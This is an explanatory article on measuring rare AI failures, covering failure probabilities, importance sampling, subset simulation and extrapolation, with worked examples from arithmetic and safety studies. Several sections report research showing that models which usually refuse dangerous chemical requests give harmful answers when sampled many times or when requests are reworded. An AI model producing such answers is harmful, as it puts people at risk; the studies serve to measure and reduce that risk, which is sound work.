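# Testing AI systems to failure and comparing them with people

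## What does it mean to test an AI system to failure?

Testing an AI system to failure means running it on many inputs, or on harder and harder ones, until it fails, and then working out how often and under what conditions it would fail in use. Engineers who certify aircraft, cars and industrial controls already work to stated failure rates. AI developers more often publish an average score on a fixed set of questions, but an average over a few thousand questions gives little information about failures that happen once in a million inputs.

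A language model that answers 999 of 1,000 test questions correctly scores 99.9%. You can't tell from this score whether the model would miss the same question again, whether that question was unusually hard, whether the other 999 resemble what users ask, or whether the grader marked them properly. A language model generates text piece by piece, usually with an element of chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The true failure rate is also uncertain. By the standard calculation, one error in 1,000 random questions is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 180, at 95% confidence.

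### The parts of a test

The system is whatever the testers run, together with its settings, which often matter. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested the arithmetic of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model of December 2025, with a fixed prompt and no calculator. Sato notes that the same model with a calculator might never reach a limit in multiplication. The model with a calculator is a different system, so a result for one does not apply to the other.

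Testers then need a failure criterion, which is the rule, grader or measurement that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example from aviation: two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. A computer can check that rule against any simulated flight. A failure criterion for conversation is much harder to write. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, concluded that rigorous testing of large language models seems almost impossible because nobody can specify exactly which answers are right. Sifakis makes an exception for language with a rigorous meaning, which includes arithmetic, formal logic and much computer code. The objection has force for open conversation. OpenAI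 acknowledges in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that when conversations are very rare, such as those about suicide, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

A failure rate is also relative to a stated set of inputs and their probabilities, called the reference distribution. People who leave this distribution vague can end up with very large numbers that mean little. For the *New York Times*, the start-up Oumi checked the AI-generated summaries that Google places above its search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches with questions from SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions, and found 85% of the summaries correct in a first round and 91% in a second, after Google had upgraded the model. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s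 AI overviews?* (2026) reports the extrapolation from more than 5 trillion searches a year to tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that every search produces a summary and that people's searches resemble SimpleQA questions. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. The Decoder reports that Google replied that the study has "serious holes".

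The failure probability is the chance that an input drawn from the reference distribution D, run once, produces a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) writes it as Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is the input, M is the model, and C is a yes-or-no property of the output, equal to 1 when the behavior of interest occurs. If D changes, the same model with the same grader has a different failure probability.

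The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a driverless car, Sifakis includes road types, speeds, weather, time of day and traffic rules. The domain determines which inputs matter, and the reference distribution adds how often each one occurs, so testers can stay inside the domain and still get the proportions badly wrong. Operators can also shrink the domain. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) mentions keeping autonomous vehicles to sunny, dry places, which lowers the risk without improving the driving. Lohn worried more that researchers usually test a model on examples from the same pool as its training data, while models in use keep encountering situations from outside that pool.

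### Two edges of competence

AI systems reach the limit of their competence either at the statistical edge, where failures are improbable, or at the logical edge, where the problems have become too hard for them.

The tail of a distribution is its improbable part, and language models have one tail over inputs and another over outputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of failures in the input tail. The researchers varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, a fraction of a juggler's golf balls are blue. The model gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, seldom got this problem wrong, and about 82% of its errors came when that fraction was 2/7. In one error, it calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A tester who used other fractions would have seen hardly any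 errors.

The tail over outputs consists of the rare responses a model gives to a single input. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied, among other things, requests for dangerous chemical information. A model may refuse such a request nearly every time but still give useful instructions if asked often enough. The researchers define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single response to it shows a given behavior, and they found many queries for which this was small (below 1%, say) but above zero. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the next time.

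The failure probability is the average of the elicitation probabilities of failure over the reference distribution, so it doesn't show whether failures are concentrated on a few inputs or spread across many. Suppose that one model always fails on one input in 1,000 and never on the rest, while another fails on every input once in 1,000 runs. Both score 99.9%, but asking again after a failure usually helps only with the second model. Kim and colleagues used a similar method to filter out failures, running each problem several times and taking the majority answer. The more runs they included in the vote, the more the remaining failures clustered on a few inputs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that good average performance is of limited value to users who cannot anticipate the failures. Users can at least anticipate failures that are tied to a recognizable kind of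 input.

Multiplication is a small example of the logical edge. Sato asked GPT-5.2 to multiply pairs of whole numbers and give only the answer, using larger and larger numbers. Every product was correct as long as neither number exceeded 126, but for 127 × 82 the model gave 10,314 instead of 10,414. Sato calls the largest size up to which every answer is correct the zero-error horizon, which is 126 here.

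A logical limit is a level or kind of problem difficulty beyond which a system fails consistently, however often it is run. A system's first error can come well before that limit. According to Sato's figures, Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, made its first multiplication error at size 43 but got 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right. The horizon also depends on the wording of the prompt. For a smaller model in the same family, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts. To find the logical limit, testers would have to keep enlarging the numbers until the model got practically every product wrong, run after run, under any reasonable prompt. The problem's difficulty must also be what causes the consistent failure. Finding two sevenths of 84 is no harder than many sums that gpt-oss-20b did correctly, so the problem about the juggler's golf balls belongs to the tail over inputs, even if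 the model gets it wrong every time.

### Rare failures at scale

Suppose a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each use, and people use the system a million times a day. The expected number of failures is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one a day. If the uses are independent, the chance of a day without a failure is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63% over a day and 99.9% over a week.

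Real queries differ in risk, so Jones and colleagues give each query its own elicitation probability and compute the chance of at least one failure in n uses as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Most of that chance can come from a few risky queries or from a very large number of nearly harmless ones.

The same arithmetic is why a small test gives so little warning. The table assumes independent uses and a test of 1,000 cases drawn from the reference distribution.

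| Failure probability | Score | Expected failures in a million uses | Chance of at least one in a million uses | Chance that a 1,000-case test shows any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 100 | almost 100% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 10 | above 99.99% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |

Raising a system's success rate from 99.9% to 99.999% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point but cuts failures a hundredfold, from 1,000 per million queries to 10. Kim and colleagues apply this arithmetic to a published figure. GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided violations in 99.9441% of cases on OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks, which means more than 500 failures per million queries of the kind in those benchmarks.

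A million uses a day is now a small number for a popular AI system. People were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,500 times a day. The audience has since grown to more than 1 billion active users as of July 2026, according to the company figure in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Rare inputs also become common at this scale. eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of 800 million weekly users talked to ChatGPT about suicide in a given week. That is roughly 1.2 million people, so the system's behavior in those conversations is a serious matter, whatever its average score.

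### Finding failures, estimating them, showing that they are rare enough

Testers may want to find a failure, estimate how often failures occur, or show that failures are rare enough. Each aim requires different evidence, and much confusion comes from using evidence for one aim to support another.

To find a failure, a tester needs only one input on which the system breaks. Engineers call the search for such an input falsification, and it can use any input in the operating domain, however improbable. The result is useful for repairs, but the number of failures found this way doesn't measure how often the system fails. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that such searches tend to converge on a single failure, either the most likely or the most severe, and leave other possible failures unexplored.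 Many safety tests of language models take a similar approach. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests that the company built around cases its existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", so multiplying them by the number of users would not give a meaningful figure.

An estimate of the failure probability has to reflect the reference distribution. The obvious method is to draw cases at random from that distribution and count the failures, but this doesn't work when failures are very rare. With n cases and a failure probability far below 1/n, the count is almost always zero, whether the true probability is one in ten billion or far smaller. Statisticians have other methods for such cases, but they require extra assumptions.

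Showing that failures are rare enough also requires a threshold, which has to be based on the consequences of a failure rather than on the test itself. Lohn collected the targets that industries set themselves. In aviation, they range from one failure in 1,000 hours for low-risk systems to one in a billion hours for the most critical. The best image classifiers of 2020 were wrong more than once in 100 uses. A classifier that processed ten images a second would have had to be 99.999997% accurate to meet even the loosest aviation target. Those classifiers are out of date, but the calculation still applies to any component that makes many decisions an hour. Even if a test accurately estimates a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that rate may be too high for the system to be used.

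Corso and colleagues allow two grounds for deeming a system safe: an estimated probability of failure below the threshold, or no failure after adequate exploration of the possible disturbances. Nearly all the difficulty with the second is in deciding whether testers have covered enough of the relevant range of inputs. Sifakis objects to the claim that a car is safe because it has driven 10 billion miles in simulation, unless someone shows how the simulated miles relate to real roads and weather. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* agrees that the number of scenarios is not what counts. Testers can refute the statement "this system never fails" with one bad run, but they cannot prove it by testing unless they try every possible input. Mathematical proof is sometimes possible for small neural networks, but Corso and colleagues judged networks with millions or billions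 of parameters generally too large for it.

### What a comparison with people adds

Where no industry has set a threshold, human performance is the natural candidate for "good enough". Sifakis gives a strict version of this idea, the replacement test, under which a machine can replace a person at a task if it succeeds in every case where the person does. This is far more demanding than beating people on average, since a machine could do that and still fail where no person would. A human baseline, meaning the measured performance of people on the same test under stated conditions, also helps check the test itself. If competent people also miss a question, the wording, answer key or time limit may be at fault. But matching human performance does not make a failure rate acceptable. Lohn observed that image classifiers already outperformed people in 2020 but were still far too unreliable for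 safety-critical industries, which had spent a century building procedures around human error. Lohn also noted that differences between human operators give some protection against the whole fleet failing in the same way, and that a million copies of one program lack this protection. Success on a test also implies different things about a person and a machine. Olawale Salaudeen, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail*, thinks the traits that explain AI models' behavior are likely very different from human ones. An examiner who watches a person multiply three-digit numbers can fairly assume that the person can also count to five. That assumption failed with GPT-5.2, which answered incorrectly when asked whether the string 11000 contains an odd or an even number of ones.

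## How can the probability of a very rare failure be measured?

In plain sampling, which statisticians call the Monte Carlo method, testers run the system on n inputs from the reference distribution and divide the number of failures by n. If the true failure probability is p, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly its typical distance from p. When failures are rare, 1 − p is almost 1, so getting a standard error of s takes about p/s² runs. To measure a failure probability of 0.00001 with a standard error of 0.000001, testers need about 0.00001/0.000001², or ten million, runs.

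The precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the testers see. If a system fails with probability p and is run n times, the expected number of failures is np, and the relative error (the standard error divided by p) is about 1/√(np). A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. Seeing that many takes about 100,000 runs if the system fails once in 1,000 uses, and 100 million if it fails once in a million. A test without any failures still sets an upper limit. For models that made no errors on a set of arithmetic problems, Kim and colleagues report that a million runs put the failure probability below 5.3 in a million, at 99% confidence. The true probability could be anywhere below that limit, whether 5 in a million or 5 in a billion.

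Nearly all of this computation goes into runs that succeed. Faster methods make failures more common in the test than in use, then correct for the difference.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, one in which failures are common, and gives each failure a weight that undoes the change. Write P(x) for the probability of input x in the reference distribution, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is a sum over all inputs:

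p = Σ P(x) × f(x)

Now choose another distribution Q, and multiply and divide each term by Q(x):

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is the average of [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x) when the inputs come from Q. Testers can therefore draw inputs from Q, record P(x)/Q(x) for each failure and 0 for each success, and average these values. This estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce every input in the reference distribution that can cause a failure.

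Suppose the reference distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely inputs, and the system always fails on one of them and never on the rest. The failure probability is 0.001. Testers who suspect the bad input draw it half the time and spread the other half of their draws over the remaining 999. Each failure is then weighted by the bad input's reference probability divided by its sampling probability, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 100 draws the testers should see about 50 failures, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.001. The number of failures has a standard deviation of 5, so the relative error is 10%. Plain sampling needs about 100,000 draws to reach the same relative error.

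The testers could do better still by drawing the bad input every time. Its weight would then be 0.001, and a single draw would give the exact answer. In general, the ideal Q contains only failing inputs, in the same relative proportions as in the reference distribution. Building it requires already knowing the failing inputs and p, so practical methods have to approximate it.

Webb and colleagues considered this problem for computer vision in 2019, and Wu and Hilton took it up for language models in 2024, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Wu and Hilton used tiny models, with at most four layers, and an artificial event, in which the model chose one particular token (a word or piece of a word) to follow a string of randomly drawn tokens. Because the models were so small, the researchers could run more than four billion random inputs to find the true probabilities,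 which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,500 runs, in which plain sampling would usually not produce the event at all.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates. It sampled more often the tokens that raised the model's internal score for the target token. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolating into the tail, which gave better estimates than plain sampling.

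### Learning where failures concentrate

Testers seldom know in advance which inputs to favor. The cross-entropy method learns this from repeated rounds of sampling, and Kim and colleagues applied it to school arithmetic. Each of their nine word problems has blanks for the names and numbers, and in their reference distribution every version of a problem is equally likely. They tested three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and counted a failure when the majority of several answers was wrong. The procedure runs as follows:

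1. Start with a distribution Q in which every value of every blank is equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems from Q, run the model, and keep the problems it gets wrong. If there are none, leave Q as it is and draw another batch.
3. Weight each of these failures by P(x)/Q(x), and work out what share of the weighted failures each value of each blank accounts for.
4. Move Q one tenth of the way toward those shares.
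5. Go through steps 2 to 4 ten times in all.
6. Mix some of the original distribution back into Q, and use the mixture for importance sampling.

In the problem about the juggler's golf balls, the fraction 2/7 accounted for about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors. Suppose the blank for this fraction has 20 possible values, so that 2/7 starts with a 5% share of the draws. If 2/7 also accounts for 82% of the failures in the first batch, its new share is 0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 5%, or about 13%. After ten such rounds, it is about 55%. Without the weights in step 3, a value that Q already favored would appear in more failures simply because it was drawn more often, and each round would exaggerate its share further.

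The other two models had similar weak spots. In a problem about mixing sugar and water for coffee, 86% of Qwen's failures came when the ratio contained one cup of water, because the model converted the cup into 16 teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for. In another problem, 81% of Gemini's failures came when an area was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

On that last problem, the cross-entropy method reached a given precision with 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling. This figure is an outlier, as the reduction for the other combinations of model and problem ranged from none to about 17-fold. There was no reduction on a problem that Gemini got wrong 2.59% of the time, where its failures were spread over many values. The reduction was also larger when the researchers took a majority vote over more answers, because the remaining failures were then more concentrated.

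Kim and colleagues measured these savings under favorable conditions. They had stored several answers to every version of every problem, so they could calculate the true failure rates. They report savings only for settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. Testers with too many inputs to run would have to choose settings without this check. The method also adjusts each blank separately, so it can learn that 35 and 43 are both risky numbers but not that the risk comes from multiplying them.

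The estimates reveal differences that an ordinary benchmark score would hide. On a problem about a fish with smaller fish attached to it, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time. Their failure rates were 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini and 0.0614% for Qwen, a 2.4-fold difference between the best and the worst. In a test of 1,000 versions, each model would most likely have made one mistake or none. But these rates are for the majority of 16 answers on versions of one word problem, so they don't show how the models rank on arithmetic in general.

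### Subset simulation

The cross-entropy method needs some failures in its early rounds, because it learns only from them. Subset simulation can start without any, since it uses near misses. It breaks a rare event into a chain of events that are each fairly common, and multiplies their conditional probabilities. If 10% of inputs pass a first threshold, 10% of those pass a second, 10% of those pass a third, and 30% of those cause a failure, the failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003. Testers can measure each factor with about 1,000 runs.

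Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used the method to measure how often a prompt makes a model produce 20,000 tokens or more, which wastes a great deal of computing. They began with 1,000 random prompts and set the first threshold at the length that the longest 10% of the responses reached. They kept the 100 prompts behind those responses and made small random changes to them, rejecting any change that brought the response back below the threshold. After 900 more runs they had a new set of 1,000 prompts, all of them above the first threshold, and used it to set the next one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026, at high reasoning effort, the run went like this:

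| Stage | Threshold in tokens | Share of prompts reaching it | Probability so far | Runs so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,719 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 8,118 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 2,800 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 0.335 | 0.000335 | 3,700 |

With the same 3,700 runs, plain sampling would have turned up about one response of that length.

The probability of 0.000335 holds only for the prompts in this experiment, which are unlike those people write. The researchers turned random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of another, much smaller model. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Some estimates changed greatly when the researchers used a different model's vocabulary. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the probability of an overlong response was 55% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with those built from the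 smaller model's. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

These estimates can still be used to compare models on the same prompts. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, had a failure probability of 1.3% at its highest reasoning setting, about 40 times Claude's, though the two companies' reasoning settings may not be equivalent. The researchers checked subset simulation against plain sampling in four cases where failures were common enough for both methods to measure. In each case, the average of five subset simulation runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from plain sampling. The researchers make no claim about the method's accuracy for much rarer events.

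Subset simulation uses only a model's responses, so outsiders can apply it to commercial systems whose inner workings are secret. But it needs a score that shows how close a run came to failing. Response length is an ideal score when failure is defined by length. There is no similar score for a model that gets 35 × 43 wrong, because its answers to the neighboring multiplications are simply right. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the example of an AI agent that deletes important data. We can tell whether the data are gone, but there may be no natural measure of how close the agent came to deleting them.

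### Rare answers to a single query

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept each query fixed, unlike the work described so far, and measured its elicitation probability, which here is the chance that a randomly sampled answer is harmful. They used 313 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark, without tricks to get around the model's safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

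The models' ranking could also change with the number of answers sampled. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, another open model from 2024, when each request was sampled a few times, but to more requests after 1,000 answers each. Repeated sampling raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer for all five models in the study, though only to 17.9% for the lowest, Olmo-3-7B.

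Plain sampling at this scale takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that was more likely to give harmful ones, then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial systems usually don't have.

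Reweighting matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With reweighting, 500 answers were enough to estimate elicitation probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 answers from the original model would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

The comparison is less reliable for the rarest answers. The researchers treated the rate in 10,000 plain samples as the true rate, but ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. They also left out the requests for which plain sampling had produced no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are far lower than they could check. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, they estimated the elicitation probability of one request at 5 in a trillion and that of a paraphrase at 1.5 in 1,000. The exact size of that gap is doubtful, but ordinary rewording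 clearly matters, because plain sampling confirmed that the riskiest paraphrases produced harmful answers sooner.

Elicitation probability depends so much on wording that one query's probability is a poor guide to the next's. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to predict the highest elicitation probability in a new set of queries. Let F(t) be the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most t. If n new queries are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one exceeds t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. For example, if one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10%, the chance that 100 new queries include at least one such query is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

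The researchers had 7,725 paraphrases, 25 for each of 309 requests. They estimated F from a random 30% of them and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. Because the split was random, nearly every request had paraphrases in both parts. The experiment therefore shows that the prediction works for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk of requests on new subjects. F calculated this way also can't be used to assess queries riskier than the worst one in the test. Forecasters use extreme-value theory for those.

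### What the sample misses

An estimate can look precise and still leave out a whole class of failures. If the system in the example with 1,000 equally likely inputs also fails on a second input, which the testers don't suspect, the true failure probability is 0.002. The unsuspected input comes up about once in 2,000 draws, so about 95% of tests with 100 draws never include it and produce an estimate of around 0.001, half the true value. In nearly all the other tests it comes up once, with a weight of almost 2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.021, about ten times the true value.

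The average over many such tests is still correct, but almost no single test gives an estimate close to the true value. The estimate now has the same variance as plain sampling, so the thousandfold gain in efficiency is lost. The testers would not notice, because they would usually still see about 50 failures, all with the same weight. If they had drawn only the input they suspected, the estimate would have been 0.001 however many draws they made.

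Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of error. For N draws, the variance of the estimate divided by p² is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

where r is the share of draws that fail, and χ² measures how far the mix of failures in the sample distribution differs from the mix in the reference distribution. With one bad input, r is 0.5 and χ² is 0, so the bracket equals 1 and 100 draws give the 10% error calculated earlier. With the second bad input, the first term is still about 1 but the other is nearly 500. A method that makes failures much more common can therefore still give very poor estimates if it favors the wrong ones. Testers can't check this properly from the weights they have observed, because χ² may depend mostly on failures that haven't turned up.

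Long answers make the weights less stable, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios between the two models' probabilities for each token. If the original model gives each token a probability just 5% higher than the altered model does, the weight of a 200-token answer is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. One such answer could outweigh all the others in the sample. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that the variance is even infinite in some problems.

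As a precaution, testers often mix the original distribution into the one they sample from, which caps the weights, as Hesterberg explained in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (1995). If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10. This is why Kim and colleagues mixed at least that much of it back in before making their final estimates. The cap limits how much an unexpected failure can distort the estimate, but testers still have to draw that failure before it can affect the estimate at all.

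Yang and colleagues designed a method that controls the weights while searching for failures. It repeatedly adjusts an altered model to make the event more likely, and restrains the model when it moves too far from the original. For the simplest kind of event, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used to train the altered model. The models were small by current standards, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to tell a risk of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show that a system meets a strict threshold.

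When a search finds no failures, importance sampling returns an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this happened often with the rarest events in Wu and Hilton's experiments. Wu and Hilton had adjusted the zeros with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, but testers wouldn't know those probabilities in practice.

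The probability of a failure can be easy to estimate even when a search finds no examples and gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that turns its input into a SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code. No search could feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but anyone can estimate the probability of that code by treating the output as random. Extrapolation from a model's internal activity needs no such search. It did worse than importance sampling in their experiments, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because it could give developers new ways to make rare failures less likely. Importance sampling leads to the familiar method of training the model on the failures that a search has found.

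Parulekar and Liu built a method related to subset simulation that works on this internal activity instead of on text, which avoids many of the zeros. Its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the model's real activity. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation method on two of three small models and about as well on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the safer error when a failure would be catastrophic.

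### What the grader gets wrong

All of these methods estimate how often the grader reports a failure, which is not quite the same as how often the system fails. The two rates are practically identical for response length and close for arithmetic, but they can differ a good deal for harmful answers. Angell and colleagues used another language model to score the answers, and acknowledge that such graders make mistakes.

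When failures are rare, a grader's false alarms usually distort the measured rate more than the failures it misses. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 runs and the grader wrongly marks one good answer in 1,000 as a failure. The measured rate will be about 101 in 100,000, roughly a hundred times too high. More runs will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it. By contrast, a grader that misses a fifth of the real failures lowers the estimate by only 20%. The exception is a grader that misses one kind of failure entirely, because it counts every failure of that kind as a success, however often they occur.

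Importance sampling can magnify a false alarm. In the example with one bad input among 1,000, each real failure has a weight of 0.002, while every other input has a weight of almost 2. If the grader wrongly reports a failure on one of those other inputs, that mistake counts as much as 999 real failures. Testers should therefore check the reported failures with the largest weights by hand before trusting the total.

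The failure criterion may also change after the test, such as when a company widens its definition of harm. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, point out that samples from an altered model may then be of little use, because researchers altered it to produce failures under the old definition. Their method samples only from the original model. It generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure and drop some of the others. It divides the weights among the copies so that the total weight stays the same.

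The researchers compared the two approaches on a small model that writes children's stories, using a toxicity score to grade the stories. With the original threshold for a toxic story, both approaches gave estimates close to the true probability of about 4 in 100,000. The researchers then lowered the threshold, which raised the true probability to about 29 in 100,000, and reused the same samples. Their own method gave estimates of 28.5 to 33 in 100,000, depending on the settings, while Angell and colleagues' method gave 12 in 100,000.

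Drawing only from the original model leaves failures fairly rare in the sample, which limits efficiency. On a different story prompt, where about one story in 80,000 was toxic, the best version of Liu and colleagues' method was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. A version that chose which unfinished stories to copy by toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient, because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will turn toxic.

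## Can a small test forecast failures over millions of uses?

Developers can forecast failures over a very large number of uses by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test. This can predict failures that are too rare to occur in the test. Developers can also replay real conversations with a new model before its release, which can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for.

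### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test with no failures still provides information about them, because some queries come closer to causing one than others. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built a forecasting method on this. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the failure. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries rises in a fairly regular way as the set grows, so a small set can be used to estimate roughly how high it will be in a much larger one.

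Probabilities are awkward to extrapolate because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. If every tenfold increase in queries multiplied the worst probability by ten, it would reach 100% at 100,000 queries and an impossible 1,000% at a million. The researchers therefore convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

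ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p but has no upper limit. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line as the score rises:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The constants a and b come from the test. A straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to the highest score. In the example, going from 100 queries to 1,000 adds about 0.41, so each further tenfold increase adds another 0.41.

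| Number of queries | −log p for the worst query | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | −0.31 | 26% |

The example draws its line through two points, but the researchers fit theirs to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, those ten scores represent risks found in roughly one query in 100 to one in 1,000. The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution, and a straight line fits one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Only checking can show whether a given model's scores are of this type.

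The researchers use the fitted line to forecast three risks. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which is about 13% in the example when n is 100,000. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 47 million exceeds a threshold of 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. If the line in the example holds for the riskiest 1% of queries, the aggregate risk over 100,000 queries is above 99%, even though the worst query would fail only about 13% of the time. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments.

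### How accurate the extrapolation is

To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They gave these to Claude models from 2024 and measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries.

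The extrapolated forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the simpler method. If the 72% and 1.7 figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 3,000). Many of these errors were differences between two tiny probabilities, since the forecasts differed from the true risk by less than two percentage points on average.

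Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they give developers false confidence. The extrapolation was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The researchers also ran a smaller experiment closer to real misuse. They sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a key term. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

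None of these checks reached a million queries. The largest forecasts covered 90,000 queries for worst-query risk and 500,000 for aggregate risk, and the researchers assembled the 500,000 by reusing queries. They expect the line to continue to much larger numbers, but a forecast for a billion uses relies on an untested part of it.

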